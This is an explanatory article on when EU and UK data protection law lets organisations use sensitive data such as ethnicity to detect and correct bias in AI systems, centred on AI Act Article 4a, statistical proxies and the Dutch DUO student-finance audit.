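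The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have moved back and forth. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text appeared to have removed the change. A recital in an early Council text suggested considering whether researchers worked methodically and systematically, which would bring back one of the EDPB's missing factors. In a further note, the Council presidency introduced a new proposal on scientific research because several delegations had asked for one.

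The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Science Europe, an association of research funders and organisations, welcomed the progress in November but asked for more changes. In its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, it asks for a definition of scientific research that depends on the nature and methods of the work rather than the innovation expected from it, and that includes basic, exploratory and reproducibility research. Nothing is final, as Parliament expects to adopt its own position only in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

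### The UK's broader test

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already added a definition of scientific research to the UK GDPR. It covers "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. The definition has applied since 5 February 2026 and, according to Privacy Laws & Business (2026), brings the law into line with existing recitals and guidance. It mentions the public interest only in connection with public health studies.

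Read alone, those words might let an AI company describe the training of almost any new product as research. *What is research related processing?* (2026), a February draft by the UK regulator, the ICO, proposes four criteria that would prevent the most obvious abuses. The work should aim at a meaningful improvement for the whole field, follow a scientific method, tackle a problem whose answer is not obvious even to experts, and produce knowledge that others could use. Copying or tweaking existing technology counts against the claim, as does building a prototype when nobody seriously doubts how to do it. A supplier that adapts a standard model to one hospital's records would therefore struggle to qualify, while one that attempts something experts are unsure is possible would have a real argument.

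Under the draft, knowledge must be shareable but need not be published, and a patent application can help to show that it is shareable. In the ICO's main AI example, a company that checks customers' faces against their identity documents finds that its system is less accurate for some groups. It studies how to reduce the bias and uses the findings only to train the algorithm to make better decisions. The ICO treats this as scientific research.

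Under the EDPB's factors, the project in the ICO's example would need much more justification, because the example includes no publication or independent researchers. The project also does not clearly meet the ICO's own criteria, since improving one company's algorithm does not obviously benefit the whole field unless the company has learned something that others could apply. The example still shows how broadly the ICO was willing to define scientific research for work on fairness.

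The ICO's *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026), updated on 18 November, also explains the safeguards that UK researchers need. For a hospital with old records, the Act also relaxes the duty to tell people about research if telling them would take disproportionate effort. Privacy Laws & Business considers this one of the Act's clearest changes. The EU's GDPR gives no such general exemption to an organisation that collected the data directly from people.

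### The AI Act's separate research exemption

The AI Act has its own research exemptions, which remove duties only under that Act. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes development work before launch, including work on commercial systems.

The AI Act and the GDPR can therefore apply differently to the same project. A triage model that a university builds purely to study diagnostic errors may be outside the AI Act, but the university still needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception under the GDPR to use the patient records. A company training a commercial triage product is also largely outside the AI Act until launch, even if its work is not scientific research under the GDPR. If a hospital decides to use the university's model on its wards, the AI Act's sole-purpose research exemption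 no longer applies, even though the model was built for research.

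## When may sensitive data be used to find and correct bias?

A published study of the triage model's miss rates might count as scientific research, but most bias checks are routine and internal. A developer that wants to use ethnicity or health data in them needs another exception to the GDPR's ban on processing such data. Since July 2026 the main one has been Article 4a of the AI Act, the bias-detection rule.

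### The gap in the GDPR

The GDPR has no exception written for bias testing. An organisation can ask for explicit consent, but consent is valid only if people give it freely. An early 2024 IAPP commentary gives the example of a mortgage applicant, who may feel pressured to agree when the bank asks about ethnicity. When people are free to refuse, many may do so, and those who agree may not be representative. The other relevant exceptions depend on an EU or national law. Marvin van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, knew of no national law in Europe that allowed sensitive data to be used for this purpose.

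In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that the Dutch dating app Breeze could, and had to, adjust its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination. According to van Bekkum, no exception allowed the company to use ethnicity data to do so.

The gap affected only some kinds of bias. EU non-discrimination directives protect six characteristics: age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not special categories under the GDPR, so an employer can check whether a recruitment tool rejects more women or older applicants as long as it has a permitted purpose and a legal basis. But our hospital group's test records contain diagnoses, so even comparing miss rates between men and women uses health data and needs an exception.

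### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The 2024 AI Act filled part of the gap with Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Recital 70*, reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, described this as a matter of substantial public interest, which linked it to the exception in Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. Deployers could not use Article 10(5). It also did not cover systems that were not high-risk, so it would not have helped the dating app.

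Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with the other duties for high-risk systems, but the amending regulation deleted it on 27 July, so it was never used. The Commission had proposed a wider replacement on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, less than six months later, as Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Analyses of the old rule, including van Bekkum's, are still useful because Article 4a(1) repeats it almost word for word.

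### The six conditions for high-risk providers

Article 4a(1) allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data only as far as strictly necessary to find and correct the biases that Article 10(2) requires them to look for. These are biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

The provider must also meet six conditions, set out in *Art. 4a AI Act* on ai-act-law.eu. In plain words:

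- (a) Other data, including synthetic data (artificially generated records) and anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- (b) Technical limits prevent the reuse of the data, and the provider protects them with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- (c) Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the provider controls and documents their access.
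- (d) No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- (e) The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- (f) The provider's records explain why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

Condition (a) may be harder to apply than it looks, because a provider often needs a sample of real sensitive data to generate realistic synthetic records. It may therefore have to rely on Article 4a before it has a substitute to test.

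The words "strictly necessary" come from the CJEU's case law on data protection. The Court requires a measure to be the least intrusive way to achieve its aim and to have a precisely defined scope. Van Bekkum concludes that providers will have to decide in advance which biases they are looking for and how their method helps to prevent discrimination. They should also use a smaller sample if one is enough, and keep it only briefly because the risk of a leak grows with time.

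The hospital's choice of fairness measure determines whose data it needs. To compare miss rates, it needs the ethnicity only of the 1,050 patients who turned out to be seriously ill. It might also want to compare false alarms, meaning patients whom the model wrongly rated as urgent. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) describes equalized odds, a standard that requires both kinds of error to be equally common in every group. Checking false alarms requires the ethnicity of patients who were not seriously ill, and an emergency department has far more of those. Until the hospital chooses a measure, it can hardly show how many people's data it strictly needs.

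The hospital also needs fewer majority patients than it has. The measured gap in miss rates is 10 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of about 5.5 points if the hospital uses all 1,000 seriously ill majority patients and about 5.7 points if it uses a random 300. The two figures are close because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 minority patients. So the hospital would struggle to justify copying the other 700 majority patients' records into the test file, but it would have a good argument for adding minority patients from earlier years.

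Even an accurate measurement of the gap is not enough to determine whether the model discriminates. Deman treats bias as a technical concept and discrimination as a legal one that depends on whether the difference has an objective justification. The AI Act does not define bias or list the biases that a provider must remove. Van Bekkum sees this as a particular difficulty for smaller providers, which may lack the expertise to decide for themselves.

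### Deployers and systems that are not high-risk

Article 4a(2) makes the larger change, giving a similar permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct biases likely to cause one of the harms listed above, and all six conditions apply. The paragraph states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

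Recital 9 of the amending regulation gives two reasons for the extension. Deployers can introduce harmful bias through the way they use a system, and systems outside the high-risk list can also be biased, such as tools that score applications for public permits or licences, which can shut some groups out of public services. The dating app could now make a case too, since it would be looking for ethnic discrimination.

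The extension matters most to hospitals when they buy a model. Suppose a supplier trained its triage software on patients in another country. Article 4a(2) lets a hospital that only uses the software rely on the exception to check it for ethnic bias among its own patients, which Article 10(5) did not allow.

Paragraph 2 appears to be wider than paragraph 1 in one respect. Paragraph 1 refers to the examination required by Article 10(2), which concerns training, validation and testing datasets. On van Bekkum's reading of the same words in Article 10(5), a provider could not use sensitive data to look for bias that came from the model itself or from the setting in which people used it. Paragraph 2 does not mention datasets, so a deployer, or the maker of a low-risk app, can apparently look for bias wherever it arises. A hospital that built its own high-risk triage model is also its deployer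 and can rely on paragraph 2 once the model is in use. An outside supplier of the same model is not a deployer, so it seems to have only the narrower permission in paragraph 1.

### What the data protection authorities asked for

In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (January 2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the Commission's proposed extension in principle but raised objections about its limits. They reasoned that using sensitive data carries risks for the people in the test set, but that undetected bias may endanger many more people once a system is on the market. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems could be complete.

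| Issue | Commission's proposal | EDPB and EDPS | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for providers of high-risk systems | "Necessary" | Restore "strictly necessary" | "Strictly necessary" |
| Standard for everyone else | "Necessary and proportionate" | "Strictly necessary" for them too | "Strictly necessary" |
| Harm that justifies the processing, for everyone else | Not spelled out in paragraph 2 | Only where the risk of harm from bias is sufficiently serious | Bias likely to cause one of the listed harms |
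| Examples of systems that are not high-risk | None | Add specific examples in a recital | One: scoring tools for permits and licences |
| Duty or permission for everyone else | Paragraph 1 "may apply" | Make clear which it is | Permission, with an express statement that there is no duty |

The legislators accepted all of the advice on strict necessity but only part of the advice on the threshold of harm. The final text limits the kind of harm and requires it to be likely, but does not require it to be serious. A "negative impact on fundamental rights" could be small, so an organisation with a minor bias problem may meet the threshold, although strict necessity still limits how much data it can use to investigate.

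The EDPB and EDPS objected to "may" on grounds of legal certainty. They could not tell whether the Commission wanted to extend to everyone the duty to examine systems for bias or only the permission to use sensitive data. If it meant a duty, they recommended replacing "may apply" with "shall also apply". The legislators chose a permission and kept "may", but now use it to state who may process sensitive data. The closing sentence on obligations removes the doubt. This choice also affects the legal basis, as discussed below.

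### Does the rule cover new data, or only data already held?

Article 4a permits providers and deployers to "process" sensitive data. The GDPR's definition of processing includes collection, so the article covers collecting new data as well as reusing existing data. Van Bekkum likewise describes the 2024 rule as allowing providers to collect sensitive data. But Article 4a does not oblige anyone to supply the data, so a patient can decline to state their ethnicity and a statistics office can decline to share its files.

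If the hospital asks new patients about their ethnicity to check the model, it avoids the compatibility test, but it must explain why it needs more sensitive data when it already holds some. It could instead use the ethnicity data that nurses recorded for care, which requires no new collection but has to pass the compatibility test because the data is being reused. A company that holds no ethnicity data, such as the dating app, can only ask people for it, unless another organisation can lawfully supply it.

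New data may also be inaccurate. Patients may describe their own ethnicity, or staff may assign it using fixed criteria, and the two methods can place the same person in different groups. Van Bekkum found no settled best practice and considers both methods compatible with human rights. The hospital should at least use one method throughout a test, because otherwise part of the gap it measures may come from inconsistent labelling.

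### Can an outside auditor see the data?

Read literally, condition (d) bars sending the data to other parties or giving them access to it. An independent auditor therefore could not receive the test file or log in to the hospital's system to view it.

A hospital could argue for a less strict reading, in which an auditor acting as its processor is not one of the "other parties". Article 4a does not define that phrase, and under the GDPR a processor is not a "third party". Condition (c) also assumes that authorised people will handle the data, and an auditor working under the hospital's authority might be one. The hospital would be taking a risk by relying on this reading before a court or regulator confirms it.

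The safer arrangement is for the auditor to write the test and the hospital's staff to run it. The auditor then receives error rates for each group, provided the groups are large enough that the figures identify nobody. The auditor must therefore rely on the hospital to run the test honestly. The auditor could check the code and the access records, but not individual patients' labels.

Condition (d) also hampers cooperation between suppliers and users. The supplier of a triage model knows how the software works, while the hospital knows its patients. Both may now use sensitive data, but condition (d) stops them from sharing with each other the data they hold under Article 4a. If the hospital finds an 18% miss rate among minority patients, it can report the figure, but the supplier will have to find the cause without the underlying records. Van Bekkum considered cooperation essential where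 providers and deployers are separate organisations, and criticised the Act for not requiring it.

Van Bekkum thinks that a provider may still receive data from a body that collected them legitimately, such as a national statistics office, and suggests that a trusted third party could reduce the need to question people directly. On that view, condition (d) restricts what a provider does with the data once it relies on the rule. The body supplying the data needs its own legal grounds for sharing them.

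### Deletion and continuing checks

Bias can appear after launch, as the mix of patients changes or nurses begin to trust the software more. Condition (e) makes this hard to monitor, because the hospital must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Van Bekkum believes legislators left continuous monitoring out of the 2024 rule to prevent providers from processing sensitive data throughout a system's life.

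Article 4a keeps the same deletion condition but now includes deployers, whose systems are already in use. Paragraph 2 also gives special attention to biases that arise when a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Legislators can therefore hardly have meant to allow only one test. The most workable reading is that an organisation may repeat the test, for example once a year or after a major update, if each round has its own justification, sample and deletion date. Keeping a permanent file of patients' ethnicity in case a problem appears would not fit the rule.

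Having to delete the data burdens some organisations more than others. The hospital keeps ethnicity in its care records for other reasons, so it has to delete only the copy it made for the test and can make a new one next year. A company that collected ethnicity solely for the check has to collect it again each time.

The rule does not cover a test that finds no bias, or one that finds bias nobody can correct. In those cases, the retention period determines when the hospital must delete the data, and Digi's forgotten test database shows the risk of leaving that date open. After deletion, the hospital can keep the error rates and the written reasons for the test, as long as they identify nobody, but it cannot repeat the calculation on the same file if somebody disputes the result.

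### Does the rule supply a legal basis?

An organisation that relies on the bias-detection rule still needs its own legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Recital 9 repeatedly calls the rule a "legal basis", which could suggest that it meets Article 6 as well as Article 9, but the recital ties the rule to Article 9(2)(g), and the EDPB and EDPS treated Articles 6 and 9 as separate requirements.

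Van Bekkum considered a legal obligation the most plausible of the six legal bases for providers of high-risk systems, because Article 10(2) requires them to examine their datasets for bias. Two later developments have weakened that argument. The duty in Article 10(2) now starts in December 2027 at the earliest, so providers cannot yet rely on it. Article 4a(2) expressly creates no duty, so organisations that rely on it will not have a legal obligation even after that date, although a non-discrimination ruling against a particular company might create one.

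Most private organisations will therefore have to rely on legitimate interests for now, and public hospitals on their public task. People can object to processing on either basis, but not to processing based on a legal obligation. If many minority patients object, the test sample shrinks and may no longer represent them. The hospital could refuse an objection only if it had compelling grounds that override the patient's interests.

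A hospital developing a triage model need not wait until 2027 to use the permission in paragraph 1. Article 4a belongs to Chapter I of the Act, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows, and Chapter I already applies. The delay leaves room to argue that paragraph 1 does not apply yet, because it permits bias work "in accordance with" parts of Article 10(2) that are not in force, but Recital 9 presents the permission as a means of preparing for those duties.

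### Why disability and digital-rights groups object

The European Disability Forum (EDF), an umbrella body for organisations of persons with disabilities, wants developers to find and remove bias. But in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, it objects to letting organisations use sensitive data without consent and decide for themselves when they need the data and how much. EDF is largely right about the second point, because Article 4a does not require a regulator's approval before the work begins, although a data protection authority can later inspect the reasons recorded under condition (f).

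EDF also fears that bias correction could become a "loophole for unpaid data extraction". Developers of sign-language software want recordings of people's faces and movements, and developers of speech recognition want the voices of people with atypical speech. The concern is serious because correcting bias and improving a product can be the same activity. If speech software fails for people with a speech impairment, the obvious correction is to train it on more of their voices, which gives the company a better product. The strict necessity test and the limits on reuse restrict this, but they don't give the speakers any payment or say in the project.

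More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked legislators to exclude children's data from Article 4a, according to EDF. The final text does not exclude them. Excluding them would have protected children from one use of their data, but made it harder for a hospital to check whether its triage model misses serious illness in disabled children.

Digital-rights groups have focused on supervision. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, warns of an oversight gap for systems that are not high-risk. Most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply to those systems, so authorities have less information to help them spot misuse of sensitive data. The gap is only partial, because the powers of data protection authorities do not depend on a system's risk class, and the EDPB and EDPS stressed that these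 authorities are the main supervisors of processing under Article 4a. It is unclear whether they have the staff to check thousands of ordinary AI systems.

EDRi also criticises the reliance on pseudonymisation, because AI tools can re-identify people in coded datasets that contain many details about each person. Emergency records contain this much detail. Article 4a lists pseudonymisation as one measure among several, so the hospital could not rely on it alone, and would be wise to leave out of the test file any detail the comparison does not need. EDRi also fears that the Data Omnibus will add more exceptions for sensitive data in AI development. ECNL, a non-profit law centre that also signed the joint position, argues in *AI Omnibus* that extending the rule to all AI systems goes against the principles of data minimisation, necessity and proportionality.

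### The UK's equality-monitoring condition

The UK has had a similar permission since 2018, though it is not specific to AI. Paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 allows an organisation to use certain sensitive data where this is necessary to find out, or keep under review, whether different groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, with the aim of promoting or maintaining that equality. The condition covers only data on racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and sexual orientation. As in the EU, the organisation still needs a legal basis.

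The condition's limits differ from those in Article 4a. An organisation cannot use the condition to make decisions about a particular person, or where the processing is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. People can also opt out in writing, and the organisation must then stop using their data within a reasonable period. This opt-out is closer to the choice EDF wants than anything in Article 4a, but if many of the hospital's 50 seriously ill minority patients used it, the remaining sample could be too small for useful testing.

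The UK condition suits continuing checks better because it expressly covers keeping equality under review. It has no equivalent of condition (d), so an outside auditor can take part more easily, subject to the UK GDPR's ordinary rules on sharing and security. The processing must be "necessary" rather than "strictly necessary". The organisation must normally have a policy document explaining how it complies with the data protection principles and how long it keeps the data.

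The British condition fits detecting bias better than correcting it. Comparing miss rates is plainly a review of equal treatment, but a hospital that retrained its triage model on patients' ethnicity to close the gap would have to argue that the retraining was also necessary for the review. Article 4a covers both steps, so an EU hospital has clearer permission to retrain its model than a British one, though the British condition more clearly permits continued checks.

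## Can bias be measured without sensitive data?

The bias-detection rule lets an organisation use sensitive data only if other data would not work effectively. Article 4a sets no standard for how well a substitute has to work, so the legal question is largely statistical. Before our hospital group uses patients' ethnicity to check its triage model, it has to work out what it could learn without that information.

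A developer testing an AI system for ethnic bias could guess ethnicity from names and addresses, ask a statistics office for group totals, search for groups the system serves badly without knowing anyone's ethnicity, or generate artificial records. It could also use real ethnicity data in encrypted form, so that nobody can read it.

### Guessing ethnicity from names and addresses

A proxy is information that stands in for something an organisation does not know. The best-known proxy for ethnicity is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which US health researchers devised to study unequal care. It combines census data on surnames with data on where people live. For a person with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is:

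P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, P(g | r) is the share of the group that lives in the area, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to a minority and the rest to the majority, and that 3 in every 1,000 members of the minority live in the area, compared with 1 in every 1,000 members of the majority. The probability that a resident with that surname belongs to the minority is then (0.40 × 3) ÷ (0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 1), or 67%.

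US regulators have relied on the method because US law generally bars lenders from recording race for loans other than mortgages, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026). A European hospital would need comparable surname tables for its own country, and it would have to process names and addresses that it would otherwise remove from a test file.

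Estimating people's ethnicity instead of asking for it may not avoid the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data. Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, and a hospital that estimates each patient's ethnicity to compare groups can hardly argue that its estimates don't reveal it.

### How much of the gap a proxy hides

Suppose a new version of the triage model misses 10% of serious cases in the majority and 18% in the minority, a gap of 8 percentage points. The hospital uses a proxy that is right for 60% of the patients it labels minority and 95% of those it labels majority. Assume for now that the proxy's errors are independent of the model's, so the model misses serious cases among mislabelled patients at the same rate as in the rest of their true group.

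Each labelled group is then a mixture:

- Labelled minority: 0.60 × 18% + 0.40 × 10% = 14.8%
- Labelled majority: 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 18% = 10.4%

The hospital measures a gap of 4.4 points, little more than half the true gap of 8. The measured gap would be the same fraction of the true gap for any pair of miss rates. If the proxy is right for a share a of the people it labels minority and a share b of those it labels majority, the measured gap equals the true gap × (a + b − 1), which here is 8 × (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 4.4.

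A smaller gap is also harder to tell apart from chance. Statisticians commonly design a test to have 80% power at the 5% level. This means it has an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists, and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not. For two groups of equal size, the number of cases needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85. The two miss rates are p₁ and p₂.

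| Step | Real ethnicity | Proxy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates | 18% and 10% | 14.8% and 10.4% |
| Sum of p(1 − p) | 0.1476 + 0.0900 = 0.2376 | 0.1261 + 0.0932 = 0.2193 |
| Gap squared | 0.08² = 0.0064 | 0.044² = 0.001936 |
| Serious cases needed per group | 7.85 × 0.2376 ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 290 | 7.85 × 0.2193 ÷ 0.001936 ≈ 890 |

The proxy therefore triples the number of patients whose health records the hospital must examine, from about 580 to about 1,780. This suggests that a proxy is not always the less intrusive choice, even though it spares patients a question about their ethnicity. It also gives a less accurate answer.

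Organisations with few serious cases have a stronger argument for using sensitive data than those with many. A hospital with 50 seriously ill minority patients would detect an 8-point gap only about 30% of the time, even with real ethnicity data and 1,000 majority patients for comparison, so it has a strong argument that a proxy would not work. A national supplier with tens of thousands of serious cases can easily find 890 per group, so it would struggle to show that it needs real ethnicity data just to find out whether a gap exists.

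The supplier may still need some real ethnicity data to learn how large the gap is. If it knew the proxy's accuracy, it could divide the measured 4.4 points by 0.55 to get the true 8. But it can learn the accuracy only by comparing some of the guesses with patients' real ethnicity. Suppose it asks 100 patients whom the proxy labelled minority, and 60 confirm the label. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, which puts the corrected gap between roughly 7 and 10 points. Chance variation in the 4.4 itself would widen that range. For an organisation with plenty of records, a small sample like this is probably the most that strict necessity would justify at first.

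### When the proxy's errors follow a pattern

The calculation above assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to the model's. Xin and colleagues tested this assumption on real data by linking North Carolina voters' self-reported race to average car-insurance premiums in their postal areas. The proxy's errors varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth, and were still related to insurance prices after the researchers controlled for other factors. Proxy race could therefore make the measured gap smaller or larger than the real one. Some earlier studies of US mortgages found that BISG exaggerated racial gaps, while other work found that it understated them.

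The same could happen at the hospital. Suppose one in ten seriously ill patients belongs to the minority. Suppose also that the majority patients whom the proxy mislabels mostly live in poor districts, and that the model misses 25% of them. The miss rate for patients labelled minority is then 0.60 × 18% + 0.40 × 25%, or 20.8%. The measured gap is 10.4 points, although the true gap is about 7.4. Part of what looks like ethnic bias would come from the model's higher miss rate in poor districts, and retraining the model on ethnicity might not fix it.

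A proxy can also miss a gap completely. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample that a model can treat the proxy groups identically and still treat the real groups differently. Passing a proxy test is therefore weak evidence that a system is fair.

Proxies sometimes perform well. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) describes a test on a standard US income dataset that records race, so the estimates could be compared with the truth. For the combination of groups that the proxy distinguished best, the estimated gap in the share of high earners was 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, and the true gap was 2.8. The test kept each person's group probabilities, which is usually better than assigning each person to a single group. But the hospital would not know in advance whether its own proxy was good.

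### The Dutch student-finance audit

In a rare case from the Netherlands, investigators first used substitutes for sensitive data and then obtained the real figures. DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, paid a grant to students who lived away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used simple rules to decide whom to check for fraud. It gave more than 350,000 students a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents scored higher, and a score of 60 or more counted as high risk. DUO staff then went through the list and chose whom to visit at home.

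The rules did not use migration background, and DUO had no data on it. According to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that tests algorithms, suspicion of bias arose in 2023, when journalists reported that 367 of the 376 students whom lawyers were helping in these disputes had a migration background. People who hire a lawyer are not a random sample, so this figure could not establish whether the rules were biased.

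The education ministry hired the consultancy PwC, which used the share of people with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood as a proxy. PwC concluded that the selection process had indirectly discriminated, meaning that neutral-looking rules had put one group at a disadvantage. The government apologised on 1 March 2024.

DUO also asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, for real figures. The office linked the students to its own records of where they and their parents were born, and released only totals for groups of students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analysed these totals, which covered more than 300,000 students. In 2014, 22% of the 248,650 grant recipients had a non-European migration background. Compared with students of Dutch origin, they were:

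- 2.0 times as likely to receive a high-risk label
- 6.2 times as likely to be on the list that staff selected for a home visit
- 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found no abuse

The staff's selection had therefore made the bias in the rules worse. The audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but suggested that their work instructions, such as one to skip student housing blocks, could have contributed. The audit could not establish whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, because DUO had checked them so much more that it was bound to find more abuse among them. The random samples were too small to correct for this.

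In written answers to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Soepboer* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the education minister said that the bias seemed stronger than PwC's study had suggested. A crude neighbourhood proxy would tend to understate the bias, because most neighbourhoods are mixed. The studies also used different methods, so the proxy may not explain all of the difference.

### Finding the affected group without labels

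In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) then asked whether an auditor without any data on origin could have spotted the problem. They applied a clustering tool, which groups people with similar characteristics, to DUO's data on 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. Their main analysis used the 214,599 students from 2014 who had a known risk category.

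The tool starts with all the students in one cluster. It repeatedly splits in two the cluster in which the high-risk labels vary most, using the students' education, age and distance from their parents, and stops when further splits would make the clusters too small. A search for the most extreme group in a large dataset will find one by chance, so the researchers formed the clusters on 80% of the data and checked the differences on the remaining 20%.

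| Cluster | Students | Typical members | Labelled high risk | Estimated share with non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | University students living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | Mainly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | Often vocational students living near their parents | 50% | 41% |

After running the tool, the researchers estimated the last column from the Statistics Netherlands totals to check whether the clusters matched the group that DUO had disadvantaged. They did, and the 2019 data gave a similar result.

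This success is limited. Without the last column, an auditor would have learned only that DUO flagged vocational students who lived near their parents, as its rules required. Somebody still had to suspect that migration background was involved. The task was also easy, because the tool sorted students by the same three characteristics that produced the score. A triage model may use dozens of measurements, and clusters based on them might have little to do with ethnicity. Results also depend on the settings. Algorithm Audit's first run of the tool, in 2024, required larger clusters and produced a high-risk cluster of 27,196 students, 53% of them labelled high risk and all from one level of vocational education.

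Comparing clusters understates a gap even more than using a proxy does. If the hospital's clusters separated ethnic groups as well as DUO's did, an 8-point gap in miss rates would shrink to about 2.5 points between a cluster with 41% minority patients and one with 10%. Other differences between the clusters, such as age, could easily hide it.

Clustering can still be a sensible first step because it needs no ethnicity data. A cluster with an unusually high miss rate would give the hospital a documented reason to look at ethnicity next. If no such cluster appears, the hospital has learned little. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts, who must decide whether a difference amounts to discrimination.

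### What happened to the students

The Dutch data protection authority concluded in November 2024 that DUO had no objective justification for its criteria and had therefore processed the students' data unlawfully, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. That month the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand from the checks between 2012 and June 2023. DUO began paying the money back in September 2025.

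In April 2026 the education ministry accepted that the state was liable for the damage (*Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, Ministerie van OCW, 2026). About 10,000 former students who had been fined or made to repay grants can accept €2,000 plus interest or ask for an individual assessment. About 12,000 who only had a home visit will be offered €500. The ministry expects the scheme to run until 2030 and cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. Some of the money will go to students who really were living with their parents, because the state treats all the evidence from the checks as unlawfully obtained.

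When an organisation holds no data on a group and does not look for a substitute, bias against that group can go unnoticed. DUO's rules, for example, were in use for over ten years before their bias came to light.

### Could the hospital use official statistics?

Linking records at a statistics office, the method that finally measured the bias, is probably the best substitute for holding sensitive data. It uses real information about people's origin, but the organisation being examined never sees any individual's origin. The method has three limits that matter for a hospital.

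Statistics Netherlands withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people and rounded the rest to the nearest ten. In the hospital's first test, the model missed 9 of 50 seriously ill minority patients. Under the same rules, the office would withhold the count of 9, so the hospital would have to combine data from several years or several hospitals.

The office must also hold the right information. Statistics Netherlands records where people and their parents were born, which is not the same as ethnicity. It counted students whose grandparents were migrants as Dutch, so the audit could not tell whether DUO had disadvantaged them. Some other countries may have no such register.

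Finally, the hospital would have to send the office a list of patients with their diagnoses and the model's ratings, which is a disclosure of health data and needs its own exception. Linking records moves the processing of sensitive data to a body better suited to it, but someone still has to process the data. Linking also works better for measuring bias than for correcting it, since a developer who wants to retrain a model to treat groups equally often needs to know each patient's group.

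### When synthetic data cannot reveal a bias

A program generates synthetic data by learning the patterns in real records, so the data can only contain patterns that were in those records or that somebody added by hand.

Suppose the hospital has records of 1,050 serious cases, including 89 misses, but the records don't include ethnicity. A generator trained on them can produce 10,500 artificial patients, about 890 of them missed. If the hospital then randomly assigns 5% of the artificial patients to the minority, the miss rate will be about 8.5% in both groups. The real gap disappears because the original records don't link misses to ethnicity. If the hospital instead programs a higher miss rate for the minority, the test will only reproduce the rate the hospital chose.

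Synthetic data have the same problem if the source records ethnicity but not the model's errors. If the model sends a seriously ill patient home and nobody later diagnoses the illness, the patient's record will wrongly show no serious illness, and a generator will copy that mistake.

Generating more synthetic patients does not help either. If the hospital generated 5,000 minority patients from its 50 real ones, an ordinary statistical test would give a falsely precise estimate of the miss rate. All the generator's information about the group comes from those 50 people, so the true miss rate would be as uncertain as before.

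The hospital can use synthetic data to test whether the model rates two artificial patients differently when they differ in only one detail, such as whether they needed an interpreter. It can also check that its testing software works before anyone opens a real patient's file. Neither use shows how often the model misses real minority patients, so the hospital could reasonably record that synthetic data would not be effective for that purpose.

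### Computing on encrypted data

Secure computation lets two parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the data. LinkedIn uses this to check its AI systems for racial bias among US members, as Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*.

One LinkedIn team estimates the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial or ethnic groups. Another team holds the AI system's scores and the outcomes. Both teams encrypt member identifiers so that they can match records without revealing who each person is. The second team then sends its encrypted scores to the first, which multiplies them by the probabilities and adds up the results without decrypting them. The second team decrypts only the totals. The measurement system then deletes all data on individual members. LinkedIn has used this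 method on two ranking systems.

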